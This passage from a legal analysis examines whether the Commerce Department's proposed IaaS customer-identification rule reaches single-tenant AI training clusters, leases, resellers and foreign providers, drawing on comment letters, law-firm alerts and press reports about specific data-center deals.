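The Department of Commerce's preamble describes the definition differently, as including "all service offerings" where the consumer does not manage or control the hardware and pays a third party for access to it. Read alone, that sentence has no software condition, which may explain why content delivery networks are among the examples. Both example contracts easily fit this description, because the lab pays another company for access to hardware that the lab does not run.

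### From one physical machine to 4,000

The definition describes a dedicated product as one that gives a single person the resources of "a physical machine," in the singular, but the example contracts provide 4,000 connected physical machines.

If the lab rented just one of the cluster's servers, it would have a dedicated IaaS product. Renting all of them doesn't change this, because the definition sets no limit on the number of servers. The links between the servers don't exclude the cluster either, because "networks" are among the resources that an IaaS product can provide.

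An operator could reply that the cluster is arguably closer to a custom-built supercomputer than to 4,000 rented servers. The lab is paying for all the machines to work on one task at once, over a specialized network, in a hall built for the purpose.

That is a fair description of the engineering, but it doesn't exclude the cluster from the definition, because the four conditions don't mention machines and a supercomputer also provides processing. The sentence about dedicated products only confirms that certain things are included, so a cluster that doesn't match it exactly can still qualify under the general conditions. For example, if the operator keeps a small management processor in each server for its own use, the lab gets slightly less than the "total" resources of each machine, but it still gets processing on which it can run its own software.

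The general conditions should also cover a virtual cluster that a lab reaches over a private line instead of the internet. The definition describes virtualized computers as "accessible over the internet", but internet access is not one of the four conditions.

The proposal's duty to report large AI training runs is another reason to include clusters. A single server cannot train a large modern model in a useful amount of time, so the duty would apply to almost nothing if renting thousands of machines together took them outside the definition. Although the order behind that duty has been revoked, the duty is still good evidence of how Commerce understood the definition in 2024. It is weaker evidence of what the drafters of the 2021 order meant.

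Law firms that summarized the proposal for clients did not see a problem with the number of machines either. DWT associated dedicated products with managed data centers and took them to mean computers set aside for one client, without commenting on the change from one machine to several.

Wilson Sonsini thought the definition was fairly narrow overall but expected Commerce to cover "certain data center operators" along with the largest cloud companies. It also suggested that companies selling large-scale computing for AI consider submitting comments.

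Other firms stressed how broad the definition was. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, told cloud companies to read it carefully and repeated Commerce's description of it as "expansive". Steptoe had warned in 2021 that the executive order's definition could cover information technology companies that do not consider themselves cloud providers.

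The four law firm alerts are short, and none analyzes a contract for a whole data hall. Law firms also have some reason to warn too many clients rather than too few. Wilson Sonsini's alert is probably the most useful, because the firm expected a narrow rule and still thought it would cover some data center operators.

### Whether a cloud has to be shared

People often think of cloud computing as something many customers share, so a data hall used by only one lab doesn't sound like a cloud. Its operator could use NIST's definition, which the proposal's wording closely resembles, to argue that it isn't one.

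| Point | NIST (2011) | Proposal (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | The ability to provision computing resources | A product or service that provides them |
| Software | "Arbitrary software" | Software that is "not predefined" |
| Control | Customer does not control the underlying cloud infrastructure | Customer "typically" does not control "most" of the hardware |
| Sharing | Resource pooling is essential | No requirement |
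| Exclusive use | Private cloud | "Dedicated" products |

Mell and Grance list five essential characteristics of cloud computing. Customers can get capacity without dealing with a person, reach it over a network, and scale it up and down quickly. The provider pools its resources to serve multiple customers and meters their use. According to Simmon, a service needs all five to count as a cloud service, and infrastructure as a service is one kind of cloud service.

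The bare-metal contract does badly on this test. The lab needed months of negotiation to get its machines, so self-service is out. It has 4,000 servers whether it needs 3,000 or 5,000, so it cannot scale quickly, and it shares with nobody. The operator's argument would then run like this:

1. Commerce took its definition of IaaS from NIST, which is part of the same department.
2. Under NIST's definition, IaaS is a kind of cloud computing.
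3. The bare-metal contract lacks several essential characteristics of cloud computing.
4. So the contract is not for IaaS, and the proposal does not cover it.

This is probably the best argument against coverage, but it fits poorly with the preamble, where the Department of Commerce called the definition "expansive" and expected it to cover a broad range of products.

The definition's wording resembles NIST's paragraph on IaaS, but neither the 2021 order nor the proposal includes NIST's five characteristics. The definition also expressly includes machines that one person has entirely to itself, and an agency that wanted to require sharing would be unlikely to give bare-metal servers as an example. NIST did not intend its categories as legal tests either. Mell and Grance wrote that their taxonomy was not meant to "prescribe or constrain" any particular way of delivering a service.

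Exclusive use would not disqualify a cluster even if NIST's test applied. Mell and Grance recognize private clouds, which are reserved for one organization but can be owned and run by a third party on the third party's premises. Simmon adds that a service meets the pooling requirement if it can serve several customers, even if it actually serves only one. The managed cluster comes close to a private cloud if the lab's research teams share it through the operator's scheduler. The bare-metal contract would still have trouble meeting the requirements for self-service and quick scaling.

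### Accounts that are easy to abandon

Finally, an operator could argue from the rule's purpose. The identity checks are aimed at attackers who abandon rented servers before investigators arrive, which a lab with a six-year contract for 4,000 servers is unlikely to do. The operator could say that Commerce should therefore read the definition to exclude such contracts.

Courts use a rule's purpose to choose between plausible readings of an unclear phrase, but this definition expressly includes dedicated machines and sets no limit on how long a customer can keep them. The proposal also has broader aims than catching attackers who disappear. Section 7.300 of the Department of Commerce's draft lists keeping records of accounts in which foreign persons have an interest, preventing malicious use of American infrastructure, and safeguarding national security generally.

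The Secretary's power to exempt particular types of account or lessee also suggests that the definition is broad, since there would be less need for that power if the definition already excluded low-risk customers. Each provider would also have to tell Commerce how many IaaS customers it has. The proposal sets no minimum, so an operator serving a single lab would report one customer.

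## Leases and lab-run hardware at the edge of the definition

In both example contracts, the operator owned the machines and repaired them. Labs sometimes take on part or all of that work, and the more they take on, the weaker the case for coverage. A site lease, where the landlord supplies only space, power and cooling, is almost certainly not an IaaS product. An equipment lease where the lab runs the machines is probably not one either, although the definition is less clear on this point and a court could disagree. The most important fact seems to be whether the owner has to keep the machines working.

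### Space, power and cooling

Under a site lease, the lab brings its own machines. The Department of Commerce's definition covers products that provide processing, storage, networks "or other fundamental computing resources", and the landlord of a bare building provides none of the three named resources. Power and cooling probably don't fall under the final phrase either. Courts usually read a catch-all at the end of a list as covering more things of the same kind, and power and cooling are not specific to computing, since frozen-food warehouses also need them.

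The landlord is in the same position as a domain name registrar, which Commerce expressly excluded. Even the preamble's much broader description doesn't cover a site lease. It includes every service where the customer pays for access to hardware it doesn't control, whereas a tenant has complete control of its hardware and can enter the hall to unplug it.

In the proposed regulation, a dedicated product provides a machine's computing resources to someone. A landlord cannot provide a tenant with machines that the tenant already has. Many landlords will also restart a server or swap a drive for a fee, but that is labor on the tenant's own equipment. DWT's link between dedicated products and managed data centers might alarm landlords unnecessarily, since they do host computers in the sense of housing them.

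If the reported roles are right, the definition therefore doesn't cover SB Energy's lease of the Ohio campus to OpenAI or the site leases that Macquarie's new company plans with Anthropic.

Calling a contract "colocation" does not by itself put it outside the definition. INCOMPAS (2024), a communications trade group, described colocation data centers as places where companies can "rent equipment, space, and bandwidth" from the owner. If the rented equipment includes servers that the owner looks after, the server rental is an IaaS product.

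### A landlord that sells connections

Landlords commonly sell network connections, such as an internet line or a cable to another tenant's machines, along with the space. The definition's list includes "networks", and any one item on the list is enough. These landlords therefore meet the condition, although the landlord of a bare building does not.

The connection still fails the software condition, which requires that the customer be able to deploy and run its own software with the product. The lab runs its training code on its own servers, and the connection only carries data to and from them. If "with" only meant using the software and the connection at the same time, every company that sells broadband would be selling IaaS.

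The preamble makes this less certain than it should be, because Commerce's examples include proxy services, which relay traffic much as an internet line does. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition answered this well when discussing virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic. It pointed out that VPN customers can only choose among fixed settings, such as the server's location, and get no computing resources for their own software. The same is true of a landlord's internet line.

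A landlord selling connections could also use CCIA's argument about cross-border information. According to a 1994 congressional report that CCIA cited, Congress meant to protect activities incident to the flow of information, whatever the means of transmission. The argument fits an international data line fairly well but would offer little support for cables between two racks in Texas.

The closest case is a landlord that supplies the network inside the cluster, including the switches that connect the lab's servers. Some switches are small computers that accept an operating system of the customer's choice. If the lab can install its own software on the landlord's switches, those switches alone might meet all four conditions, even though the lab owns every server. This result would be strange, but it follows from the definition's wording. The landlord could avoid it by having the lab supply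 the switches.

### The building owner in Example 4

The proposal mentions colocation once, in the last of four examples that illustrate the duty to report AI training. The example is part of section 7.308 of the proposed regulation, so it would carry more weight than anything in the preamble. The Department of Commerce gave these facts:

- Corporation A is American and has agreed to train a model for Corporation B, which is foreign.
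- The training will run on computing infrastructure "co-located in a facility owned by Corporation C".
- The model will meet the technical conditions for a large AI model that could be used in malicious cyber activity.

Commerce's answer is that this is a covered transaction and that Corporation A is responsible for reporting the training run.

Corporation C owns the building where the training happens, yet Commerce did not ask it to report anything. That fits the reading of site leases above. Corporation A is also the more sensible company to report, since it deals with the foreign customer and knows what the customer is training.

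But Commerce only named the company that files one report, and did not write that building owners are outside the rule. The example leaves several other points open:

- It doesn't identify the owner of the machines. Corporation A could own them or lease them from a fourth company.
- It doesn't rule out that Corporation C supplies more than the building. If C owned and maintained the machines, C would be a bare-metal operator, and a report from A would not obviously release C from its own duties.
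- It doesn't cover a foreign company that moves its own machines into C's building and trains the model itself. Corporation A then drops out of the story.

The last of these is a gap. The landlord provides no computing, and the foreign company uses its own hardware without offering it to anyone else, so it seems nobody would have to report. A foreign lab that obtained enough chips could train a large model in a rented American data hall without triggering this part of the proposal.

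Example 4 is also less likely than the definition to remain in a final rule. It illustrates the training reports, which Commerce based on the order that President Trump revoked. If Commerce finalized only the identification rules, it could drop the example, leaving no passage that deals with building owners.

There is little other evidence. The proposal never mentions data centers. Its cost estimates count IaaS providers and telecommunications resellers, with no separate category for landlords or leasing companies. Neither the Internet Infrastructure Coalition nor CCIA raised colocation or leasing in its comments. The coalition's members include data centers, which would have had good reason to object if they expected the rule to cover plain colocation. But the coalition's silence is weak evidence, because it had so many larger objections.

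### Machines without upkeep

An equipment lease is harder to classify because it meets all four conditions in the definition when they are read literally. The leasing company offers a consumer, the lab, a product that provides processing and runs whatever software the lab installs. The lease also looks like a dedicated product, since one customer gets all the computing resources of each machine. AI XPV Platform's lease of TPU racks to Anthropic fits this description, although the company's role is purely financial.

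An ordinary laptop also meets the four conditions. A shop that sells laptops offers consumers a product that provides processing and storage and runs software they choose. Commerce presumably did not want computer shops, or firms that lease office computers to accountants, to run customer identification programs. The four conditions therefore need some further limit.

The most natural limit on the definition is that someone other than the customer must keep the hardware running. Several passages in the Department of Commerce's proposal support this limit, some more strongly than others.

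In the preamble's background discussion, Commerce described IaaS as a way to use servers offered "for rent or lease" without taking on their direct maintenance and operating costs. This passage is the most useful because it separates IaaS from buying a laptop, which leaves the buyer with those costs. A lab that pays for its own electricity and repairs also bears them. Executive Order 13984 describes IaaS in similar terms, but in both documents the description is introductory and not part of the definition.

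The definition's statement that the consumer "typically" does not control most of the hardware is not a strict condition. But it still describes the kind of product Commerce had in mind, and a lab that runs every machine is far from typical. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* states that the provider typically manages and controls the hardware, whereas a leasing company like AI XPV Platform manages none. Jones Day's *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Regulation of IaaS Providers* (2021) had also described IaaS as typically using hardware that consumers don't manage or control.

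An equipment lease only partly fits the preamble's broad description, because the lab contracts with a third party for access to hardware but also controls that hardware. Since Commerce wrote only that the definition "includes" such services, the description doesn't exclude the lease by itself.

**Managed and unmanaged products.** Even the provider of an unmanaged product has to keep it available, which is more than a leasing company does if its job ends at delivery. This too is only a sign that Commerce didn't mean to cover such leases, because the definition doesn't state that every product must be either managed or unmanaged.

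The order does, however, refer to foreign persons "acting as a lessee or sub-lessee of these products or services", which shows that a lease can be a contract for IaaS. But "these products" are IaaS products, so the phrase covers only leases of something that already qualifies as IaaS. In the proposed regulation, "lessee" appears only in section 7.306, on exemptions.

The proposed duties suit a leasing company badly. A provider would have to collect the IP addresses from which a foreign customer uses or administers its account, but a leasing company normally has no connection to the machines after delivering them. Leasing companies and cloud providers differ less in what they could put in the training reports. SIIA (2024), a software and information industry group, told Commerce that cloud providers normally see only how much capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. A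 leasing company knows how many machines it delivered and of what type, though it can't tell whether they are switched on.

Industry commenters also treated control of the hardware as part of what makes something IaaS. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition presumed that "direct providers" are the companies that own and operate the facilities and equipment. It also argued that a criminal could buy a cheap used computer, and that rented infrastructure is less dangerous because its provider keeps control and can detect abuse. A lab running leased machines is much closer to the buyer of the used computer. SIIA warned that foreign customers might respond to the rule by moving their work to "on-premises infrastructure", which would make sense only if the rule doesn't cover hardware that customers run themselves. This is weaker support for excluding leased machines, since customers often own their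 on-premises hardware.

Provider control is not enough to make a service IaaS, however. BSA (2024), another software trade group, read the definition as already excluding platforms and finished software, even when the seller manages all the underlying machines, because the customer is using something predefined. Together, the two limits restrict IaaS to services where the provider keeps the hardware running and the customer chooses the software, which excludes both equipment leases and finished software.

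A lease under which the lab runs and repairs the machines is probably not an IaaS product. A court that applied only the four conditions could decide otherwise, but it would then have to address whether leased laptops are IaaS products too.

### One contract in three versions

Variations on the example of the 4,000 servers in Texas show where the change happens. In each version below, the same American company owns the servers and the data hall, the term is six years, and the lab installs all the software.

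| | Full service | Shared upkeep | Lab-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed parts | Owner finds and replaces them | Lab finds them; owner supplies and fits new ones | Lab does everything |
| Electricity | Included in the price | Lab repays the owner's metered cost | Lab buys it from the utility |
| Access to the hall | Owner's staff | Both companies' staff | Lab decides who enters |
| If machines stop working | Lab pays less | Lab pays less if too many are down | Lab pays in full |
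| IaaS product? | Almost certainly | Probably | Probably not |

The full-service version is the bare-metal rental. In the lab-run version, the owner gives the lab control of the equipment and site and collects rent, so the contract amounts to a combined equipment and site lease.

The definition deals reasonably well with arrangements where the lab and the hardware's owner share the work of running it. It covers managed products even if the provider does only part of the maintenance, and it allows for the customer controlling some of the hardware. A lab's engineers may read the error logs and tell the owner's technicians which boards to replace, but the owner still has to deliver working machines and loses money when it fails to.

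The electricity bill probably matters less than the background sentence suggests. Commerce referred to "direct" operating costs, and a lab that repays the owner's bill arguably bears the cost indirectly, as every cloud customer does through the price. It would also be odd if the rule's coverage of the same hall changed whenever the parties changed how they billed for power. Anthropic's uncapped fuel costs at some sites likewise show that it bears a price risk without establishing who keeps the machines running.

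Changing one fact at a time gives a better idea of what matters:

- Suppose the lab in the shared version must pay in full even when machines are down. The owner now promises only spare parts and the labor to fit them, which is close to a warranty. A warranty doesn't turn a leased laptop into IaaS, so this contract would be near the line and could go either way.
- Suppose the lab in the lab-run version hires a maintenance firm. Nothing changes, because the firm works for the lab, and the lab still decides what happens to the hardware.
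- Suppose the lab owns the servers in the full-service version and the operator does all the same work. The operator is then selling labor and space. It may be running the cluster, but it isn't providing the processing, and the contract is probably not for an IaaS product.

The length of the term, the amount of rent, and the name on the contract make no difference in any version.

### Whether a rental can escape by becoming a lease

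An operator could not avoid the proposed rule by retitling its full-service contract "Equipment Lease Agreement", because a lease can be a contract for IaaS. The operator would still be offering the same product as long as it had to keep the machines running.

If the contract is changed so that the lab really does take over repairs and the risk of breakdowns, the owner is no longer providing the same thing, so the proposal would probably not cover the new arrangement, even if the parties made the change to avoid the rule. This would be expensive for the lab, which would need its own technicians and spare parts and would have to pay for machines that don't work.

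A cheaper method is to divide the work between companies, as in Anthropic's arrangement at Lake Mariner. AI XPV Platform leases it the machines, and Fluidstack supplies the space and operating services. If Fluidstack only runs the site and maintains the machines, neither contract alone looks like an IaaS product, because the lease doesn't include upkeep and Fluidstack doesn't provide the machines. Together, the contracts give Anthropic much of what it would get from a bare-metal rental. Nothing suggests that the companies chose this structure with the dormant proposal in mind, and the lenders' wish for collateral is enough to explain it.

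A court might read two such contracts as one if related companies signed them together and neither made sense without the other. It would be much harder to read them that way if the companies were unrelated and each was paid for its own part.

The proposal's anti-evasion wording would not help Commerce here. The definition of a "transaction" includes any arrangement with a structure "designed or intended to evade or circumvent the application of § 7.307", the section on special measures. The wording doesn't mention section 7.302, on customer identification, or section 7.308, on training reports.

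Even if the anti-evasion wording applied, it would do little to cover equipment leases. A lease is already a transaction, because the definition of "transaction" begins with any exchange of value for a good or service. But a lease doesn't involve an IaaS product, and the anti-evasion wording doesn't change what that term means. Special measures have the same limit, because they restrict "Accounts", which exist only where someone has set up a business relationship to provide IaaS products.

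The enforcement section, 7.309, prohibits conspiring to break the rules. It also prohibits misleading the Commerce Department or concealing a material fact in connection with compliance. An operator that described a full-service rental to Commerce as a lab-run lease could violate this second prohibition, but two companies that openly signed a lab-run lease would have nothing to conceal. To cover them, Commerce would have to change the definition of an IaaS product, for example by including leased machines above a certain amount of computing power, regardless of who maintains them.

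## Which company is the provider and which is a foreign reseller

Even when a cluster is clearly an IaaS product, it isn't obvious which company on a site with several has to identify the customer. The proposal places most of its duties on "U.S. IaaS providers of U.S. IaaS products". This phrase contains a provider test, which depends on who offers the product, and a product test, which depends on who owns the product or where it runs.

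For a cluster in the United States, the provider is normally the company that signs the contract with the lab, even if it owns neither the building nor the machines. A foreign company that rents the cluster from an American operator and resells access to it is a foreign reseller, and the operator has to make sure the reseller runs proper identity checks. The proposal does not cover a foreign company that buys its own machines and runs them abroad, however large its customer is.

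### Two tests in one phrase

In the Department of Commerce's draft, a US IaaS provider is any US person that offers any IaaS product. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, entities organized under US law and anyone located in the United States. The definition sets no minimum size, and renting out computers doesn't have to be the company's main business. SpaceX, a rocket maker, would be a provider if its contracts with Anthropic are for an IaaS product.

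A U.S. IaaS product is an IaaS product that a US person owns or that anyone operates within the United States. These two tests can give different answers for the same cluster, but meeting either one is enough.

| Machines | Offered by a US person | Offered by a foreign person |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States | Meets both tests | U.S. product, but no U.S. provider |
| Abroad, owned by a US person | Meets both tests | U.S. product, but no U.S. provider |
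| Abroad, owned by a foreign person | U.S. provider, but perhaps not a U.S. product | Meets neither test |

The 2021 order needed a separate term for the product because its special measures can target foreign persons who offer American infrastructure to attackers, and those persons are not U.S. providers.

"Owned" is an awkward word here because an IaaS product is usually a service, which can't be owned the way a server can. The table is based on the assumption that it means owning the machines. But if an American company rents a whole cluster in Norway from its Norwegian owner and re-rents it to a lab, the American company arguably owns the offering, though not the machines. Commerce also says in the preamble that it considers reseller accounts to be IaaS products, and an American company can own an account. On that reading, the Norwegian cluster becomes a U.S. product. This seems a strained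 way to bring foreign machines under an American rule, but the draft doesn't exclude it.

Section 7.308 places the duty to report AI training on "each U.S. IaaS provider", without adding "of U.S. IaaS products". Under a literal reading, the American company would have to report a covered training run in Norway no matter who owns the product. Commerce may not have intended the omission to matter, because it also uses the shorter phrase in the sections on identification programs.

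### Four companies on one site

Suppose the operator of the 4,000 servers in Texas were instead four American companies. One owns the hall, another owns the machines, and a third maintains them. The fourth, the seller, rents the hall, leases the machines, hires the maintenance firm and signs the contract with the lab.

| Company | What it supplies | Is it a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Space, power and cooling, to the seller | Almost certainly not |
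| Leasing company | Machines without upkeep, to the seller | Probably not |
| Maintenance firm | Labor, to the seller | Almost certainly not |
| Seller | Working machines, to the lab | Yes |

The seller is the provider, even if it has only ten employees and owns no computing equipment, because it is the only one of the four companies that promises the lab working machines. The proposal's definition of a customer supports this, because it depends on having a contract with the provider, and the lab's only contract is with the seller. A broker who introduced the lab to the seller for a commission would probably not be a provider, even if the broker did all the marketing, because the lab's account is with the seller.

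The seller knows the lab's name, billing details and contacts, which is most of what an identification program has to collect, but it may know little about how the lab uses the machines. The maintenance firm sees the power draw and the failed parts but has no duty to report this to anyone.

More than one company can be a provider. If the leasing company also keeps the machines running, it offers the seller an IaaS product of its own. The leasing company then becomes a direct provider and the seller becomes its reseller. Both have duties, and the landlord's position does not change.

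Even if a Singaporean fund owned the machines, the cluster would still be a U.S. product because it runs in Texas, and the seller would still be the provider. If the lab instead signed separate contracts with all four companies, much as Anthropic does with two at Lake Mariner, there might be no provider, because no company would be offering the complete product.

### Branches, subsidiaries and foreign sellers in Texas

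The Texas example would be harder to decide if the seller were Irish. The product would still be American, but the seller would be a US person only if it were "located in the United States", and the proposal doesn't define "located".

The phrase "located in the United States" must cover some companies organized abroad, because the definition of a US person covers companies organized under US law separately. A foreign company with a staffed office in Dallas is probably located in the United States. The answer is less clear for a foreign company whose only US presence is a set of leased machines maintained by contractors. If that company isn't a US person, no one at the site is a provider. The company isn't a foreign reseller either, because the leasing company supplies the machines without maintaining them and so never gave it an account for an IaaS product.

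That gap is probably narrow in practice. A foreign company that takes on a data hall and thousands of servers in Texas would very likely set up a US subsidiary to sign the leases, if only because landlords and lenders would want one. The subsidiary would be a US person because it would be organized under US law.

The same definition determines how the rule would treat American companies abroad. The proposal expressly includes an American entity's foreign branches, which are part of the entity itself, but the Department of Commerce excluded foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies, in the preamble.

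The proposed regulation doesn't repeat that exclusion. It hardly needs to, because a company organized in Norway under Norwegian law isn't a US person unless it is somehow located in the United States. But it means that an American cloud company could serve the same lab from the same Norwegian hall with or without identification duties:

- If it signs the contract through its Oslo branch and owns the machines, it is a U.S. provider of a U.S. product.
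- If a Norwegian subsidiary owns the machines and signs the contract, the cluster meets neither test.
- If the American parent owns the machines and the subsidiary signs the contract, the product is American and the subsidiary is not a provider. It may still be a foreign reseller.

The last arrangement could unexpectedly make the subsidiary a reseller. The preamble says that a subsidiary isn't a provider, but it doesn't say that a subsidiary can't be a reseller. If the parent keeps the machines running and supplies them to the subsidiary under a written agreement with recorded charges, that agreement looks a lot like an account. The parent would then have to make sure that the subsidiary had an identification program. The parent could reply that "business relationship" means a relationship between independent businesses, but the draft doesn't include the word "independent".

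### American resellers

A U.S. reseller is a U.S. person that holds an account to offer cloud products to someone else. The Department of Commerce treats every such reseller as a provider, partly because the 2021 order refers to sub-lessees. The general definition of a provider would probably produce the same result, because a company that re-rents servers is offering them.

A reseller has to start from another company's IaaS product. Oracle is not a reseller in this sense at Abilene, because it leases only the building and buys the chips itself.

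A U.S. reseller would need its own identification program. It could adopt the first provider's program by agreement, but it would still be responsible for establishing who its customers are. According to the preamble, a provider need not verify an American customer's identity unless, among other things, the customer resells some or all of the account to a foreign person. So if an American operator rents a cluster to an American reseller, and the reseller rents it to a foreign lab, both companies may have to check the lab.

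The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that the provider and the reseller don't have the same information. The reseller often has the only relationship with the final customer and collects the payments. It also guards its customer list, since a supplier with that list could sell to those customers directly. The coalition asked Commerce to divide the duties according to each company's place in the chain.

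This complaint is fair for ordinary web hosting, where a wholesaler may not know who its resellers' thousands of customers are. It is weaker for a cluster with one user, because an operator that has set aside a data hall for six years will usually find out whose work it is running. The reseller also has only one customer's name to protect, although it may have a strong reason to do so if that customer is its entire business.

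An American lab that rents a cluster and sublets half of it to another AI company is reselling an IaaS product, which makes it a provider. The lab isn't a provider if it instead trains a model on the cluster and sells access to the model, because its customers can't install their own software. The coalition asked Commerce to confirm that companies that build applications on rented servers aren't providers either. It complained that the draft doesn't define when combining a rented product with other functions turns a resale into a different service.

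### The companies Commerce had in mind

The Department of Commerce's cost estimates for the proposal give some idea of the businesses it had in mind. The low estimate of 25 firms covers a "core group" of providers and assumes they sell everything directly. The high estimate of 1,837 adds every telecommunications reseller, though Commerce conceded that most of them probably don't sell IaaS. It also said that four large providers, which it didn't name, dominate the market.

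Commerce then assumed that each firm opens between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year that need checking. Each check would take an operations manager about 20 minutes and cost $39. Commerce also estimated that a provider would take an average of 20 minutes to report a foreign person's AI training. The annualized cost across all firms and tasks came to between $270,672 and $171.7 million.

A company with a single-tenant cluster doesn't resemble any of this. It might open one account in six years. Commerce's low figures imply the following costs for such a company:

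| Task | Cost | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | $1,806 | Once |
| Writing an identification program | $9,440 | Once |
| Checking the one customer | $39 | Once |
| Updating the program | $4,872 | Every year |
| Certifying it to Commerce | $1,729 | Every year |

Nearly all the cost is for maintaining a program that has nobody new to check. The sums are tiny compared with the price of a cluster, so they give no reason to expect Commerce to leave such companies out. Judging by these sums, though, nobody at Commerce seems to have been thinking about a provider with one customer.

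The definition covers "any" US person that offers "any" IaaS product, and a cost estimate based on firms with hundreds of new accounts doesn't change that. An operator with one account would therefore have a weak argument that the rule shouldn't apply to it. Commerce considered excluding all small businesses but decided against it, because attackers could use even a small provider to reach the wider network. A small company that exists only to hold one lab's contract would get no exemption for its size, though it could design a customer identification program to suit its size.

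The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the estimates were far too low. Most of its case rests on these comparisons:

- In a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, a single customer review took between 31 and 210 days and cost between $500 and $4,500.
- Nearly all the banks in the survey had between 500 and 3,000 full-time staff on this work.
- One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work, and more than $1 million, to set up a program.
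- The internet has nearly 200 million live websites, so 1,000 new accounts per firm is much too low if web hosting counts as IaaS.

The coalition also pointed out that providers rarely ask who owns their corporate customers, and that ownership is often confidential. A provider might have to trace owners who hold their stakes through other companies.

The coalition and a firm that sells compliance software both have an interest in high numbers. Banks check for money laundering under much older and stricter rules, so their costs are probably an upper limit for cloud companies. The number of websites is irrelevant to dedicated clusters. But the coalition is surely right that 20 minutes isn't enough to check a large corporate customer. Tracing the owners of an AI lab with several rounds of investors and a few holding companies could easily take days. Even at the banks' highest figure of $4,500,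 a company with one customer would pay less for the check than for one yearly update of its program.

Commerce's arithmetic is not very reliable either. It estimated that reviewing 500 notifications would cost the government $409,200, with two staff each spending ten hours per notification at $102.30 an hour, but those inputs give $1,023,000.

### What a foreign reseller has to do

A foreign reseller is a foreign person that has set up an IaaS account to provide IaaS products "subsequently, in whole or in part, to a third party". According to the preamble, the account is with a U.S. provider.

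The Department of Commerce would not regulate the reseller directly. It would regulate the American provider and make it responsible for the reseller's identification program. The American provider would have to:

1. notify Commerce about the reseller's program before supplying a new reseller
2. certify the program every year and list all its foreign resellers
3. give Commerce a copy of the program within ten days of a request
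4. act on any evidence that the reseller isn't following the program, or isn't making a good-faith effort to prevent abuse.

Commerce estimated that educating foreign resellers would cost a provider $15,730, mostly for three weeks of a manager's time. It guessed that about half of all providers have at least one foreign reseller. It couldn't estimate how many resellers there are, because providers keep that information private.

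The duty to end the relationship within 30 days is the harshest part, although the draft regulation is milder than the preamble. Section 7.303 first requires the provider to take steps to close the account. The 30-day limit then applies if the provider knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if continuing the relationship would increase the risk of malicious use. This seems to give the reseller some time to fix the problem, but the section doesn't state when the 30 days begin. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a provider couldn't protect itself by choosing not to investigate.

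A large cloud company can drop one reseller out of hundreds with little trouble, but an operator that has rented its only cluster to a foreign reseller would lose all its income within a month, possibly while still owing money on the machines. That gives the operator a strong reason to believe whatever the reseller tells it. It would also need a right to terminate in the original contract, and its lenders would not like that clause. Commerce seems to have anticipated some of this, since it asked for comments on the contractual difficulties of ending a reseller relationship. The Secretary could exempt a provider with respect to a particular reseller that follows good security practice.

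All of this depends on Commerce finding a new legal basis for the reseller duty.

### A whole cluster passed to one lab

Suppose a Singaporean company rents all 4,000 servers in a Texas cluster from an American operator and passes them to a single lab for the full six-year term. The company might argue that it is not a "reseller", because the word suggests a business that buys in bulk and sells to many customers.

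The Singaporean company still meets the definition of a foreign reseller. "In whole" covers a company that passes on everything it rents, and "a third party" can be a single customer. The company's six-year contract with the operator counts as an account. The operator would therefore have to make sure that the company has a complete identification program for its one customer.

The reseller would collect and keep the lab's details, so the operator and Commerce would not necessarily learn who the lab is. The yearly certification form requires the number of customers and a description of the customer base, but not names, except perhaps for customers whose identity is still unverified. Investigators could at least go to the reseller knowing that it is supposed to have the records, which they cannot count on today.

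Several variations are less clear.

If the Singaporean company assigns its contract to the lab and leaves the arrangement, it hasn't resold anything. The lab becomes the operator's customer, and the operator has to identify the lab directly.

**Companies in one group.** A foreign lab could have its Singaporean subsidiary sign the contract while engineers at the parent use the cluster. The parent is a separate legal entity, so it is arguably a third party and the subsidiary a reseller. If the parent isn't a third party, it might also escape the owner checks, because only an individual can be a beneficial owner. The operator would still have to collect the location from which the customer will use the cluster, which might reveal the arrangement.

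The proposed rule defines a foreign reseller as a foreign company or person that established an account "to provide" products to others. This wording leaves room to argue that a foreign company isn't a reseller if it rents a cluster for its own research and sublets it two years later, because it didn't open the account for that purpose. A court could instead look at what the account is for now.

Section 7.303 applies to providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resellers to resell their products. If a customer secretly sublets a cluster, the operator probably hasn't allowed it, provided its contract forbids subletting and it has no reason to suspect any. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted the definition of a reseller account to include only products bought for resale with the provider's express permission. That would be clearer, but it would also reward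 operators for never asking whether their customers sublet, unless Commerce kept some duty to act on suspicion.

### Buying the machines instead of renting them

A foreign company can stay outside the proposed rule by buying its own machines. Suppose the Singaporean company buys 4,000 servers, installs them in Singapore and rents them all to one lab. It is not a U.S. provider, because it is a foreign person. The cluster is not a U.S. product, because a foreign company owns it and it runs abroad. The company is not a foreign reseller either, because it has no account with an American provider. Selling the servers does not make their manufacturer an IaaS provider.

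A lab may get the same service from a foreign provider as from an American one, on the same American-designed chips. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that identity checks would drive customers to foreign providers. Switching is a realistic option for large clusters because a single customer's commitment can pay for the machines.

Datasection, a Tokyo company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure, appears to have built its business this way. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, was using Datasection's chips. Benzinga (2025), summarizing that report, wrote that Datasection owns the Nvidia B200 processors in a data center near Osaka and rents out their computing capacity. Datasection has contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with one large customer for a significant portion of its 15,000 processors, according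 to a passage from the newspaper quoted by Wccftech. People familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent and said it deals with Datasection through a third party.

*Barron's* also named Tencent. Its source had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection has not confirmed the connection. Its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable. Tencent's role is likely but not certain, because two established newspapers reported it but relied on unnamed sources.

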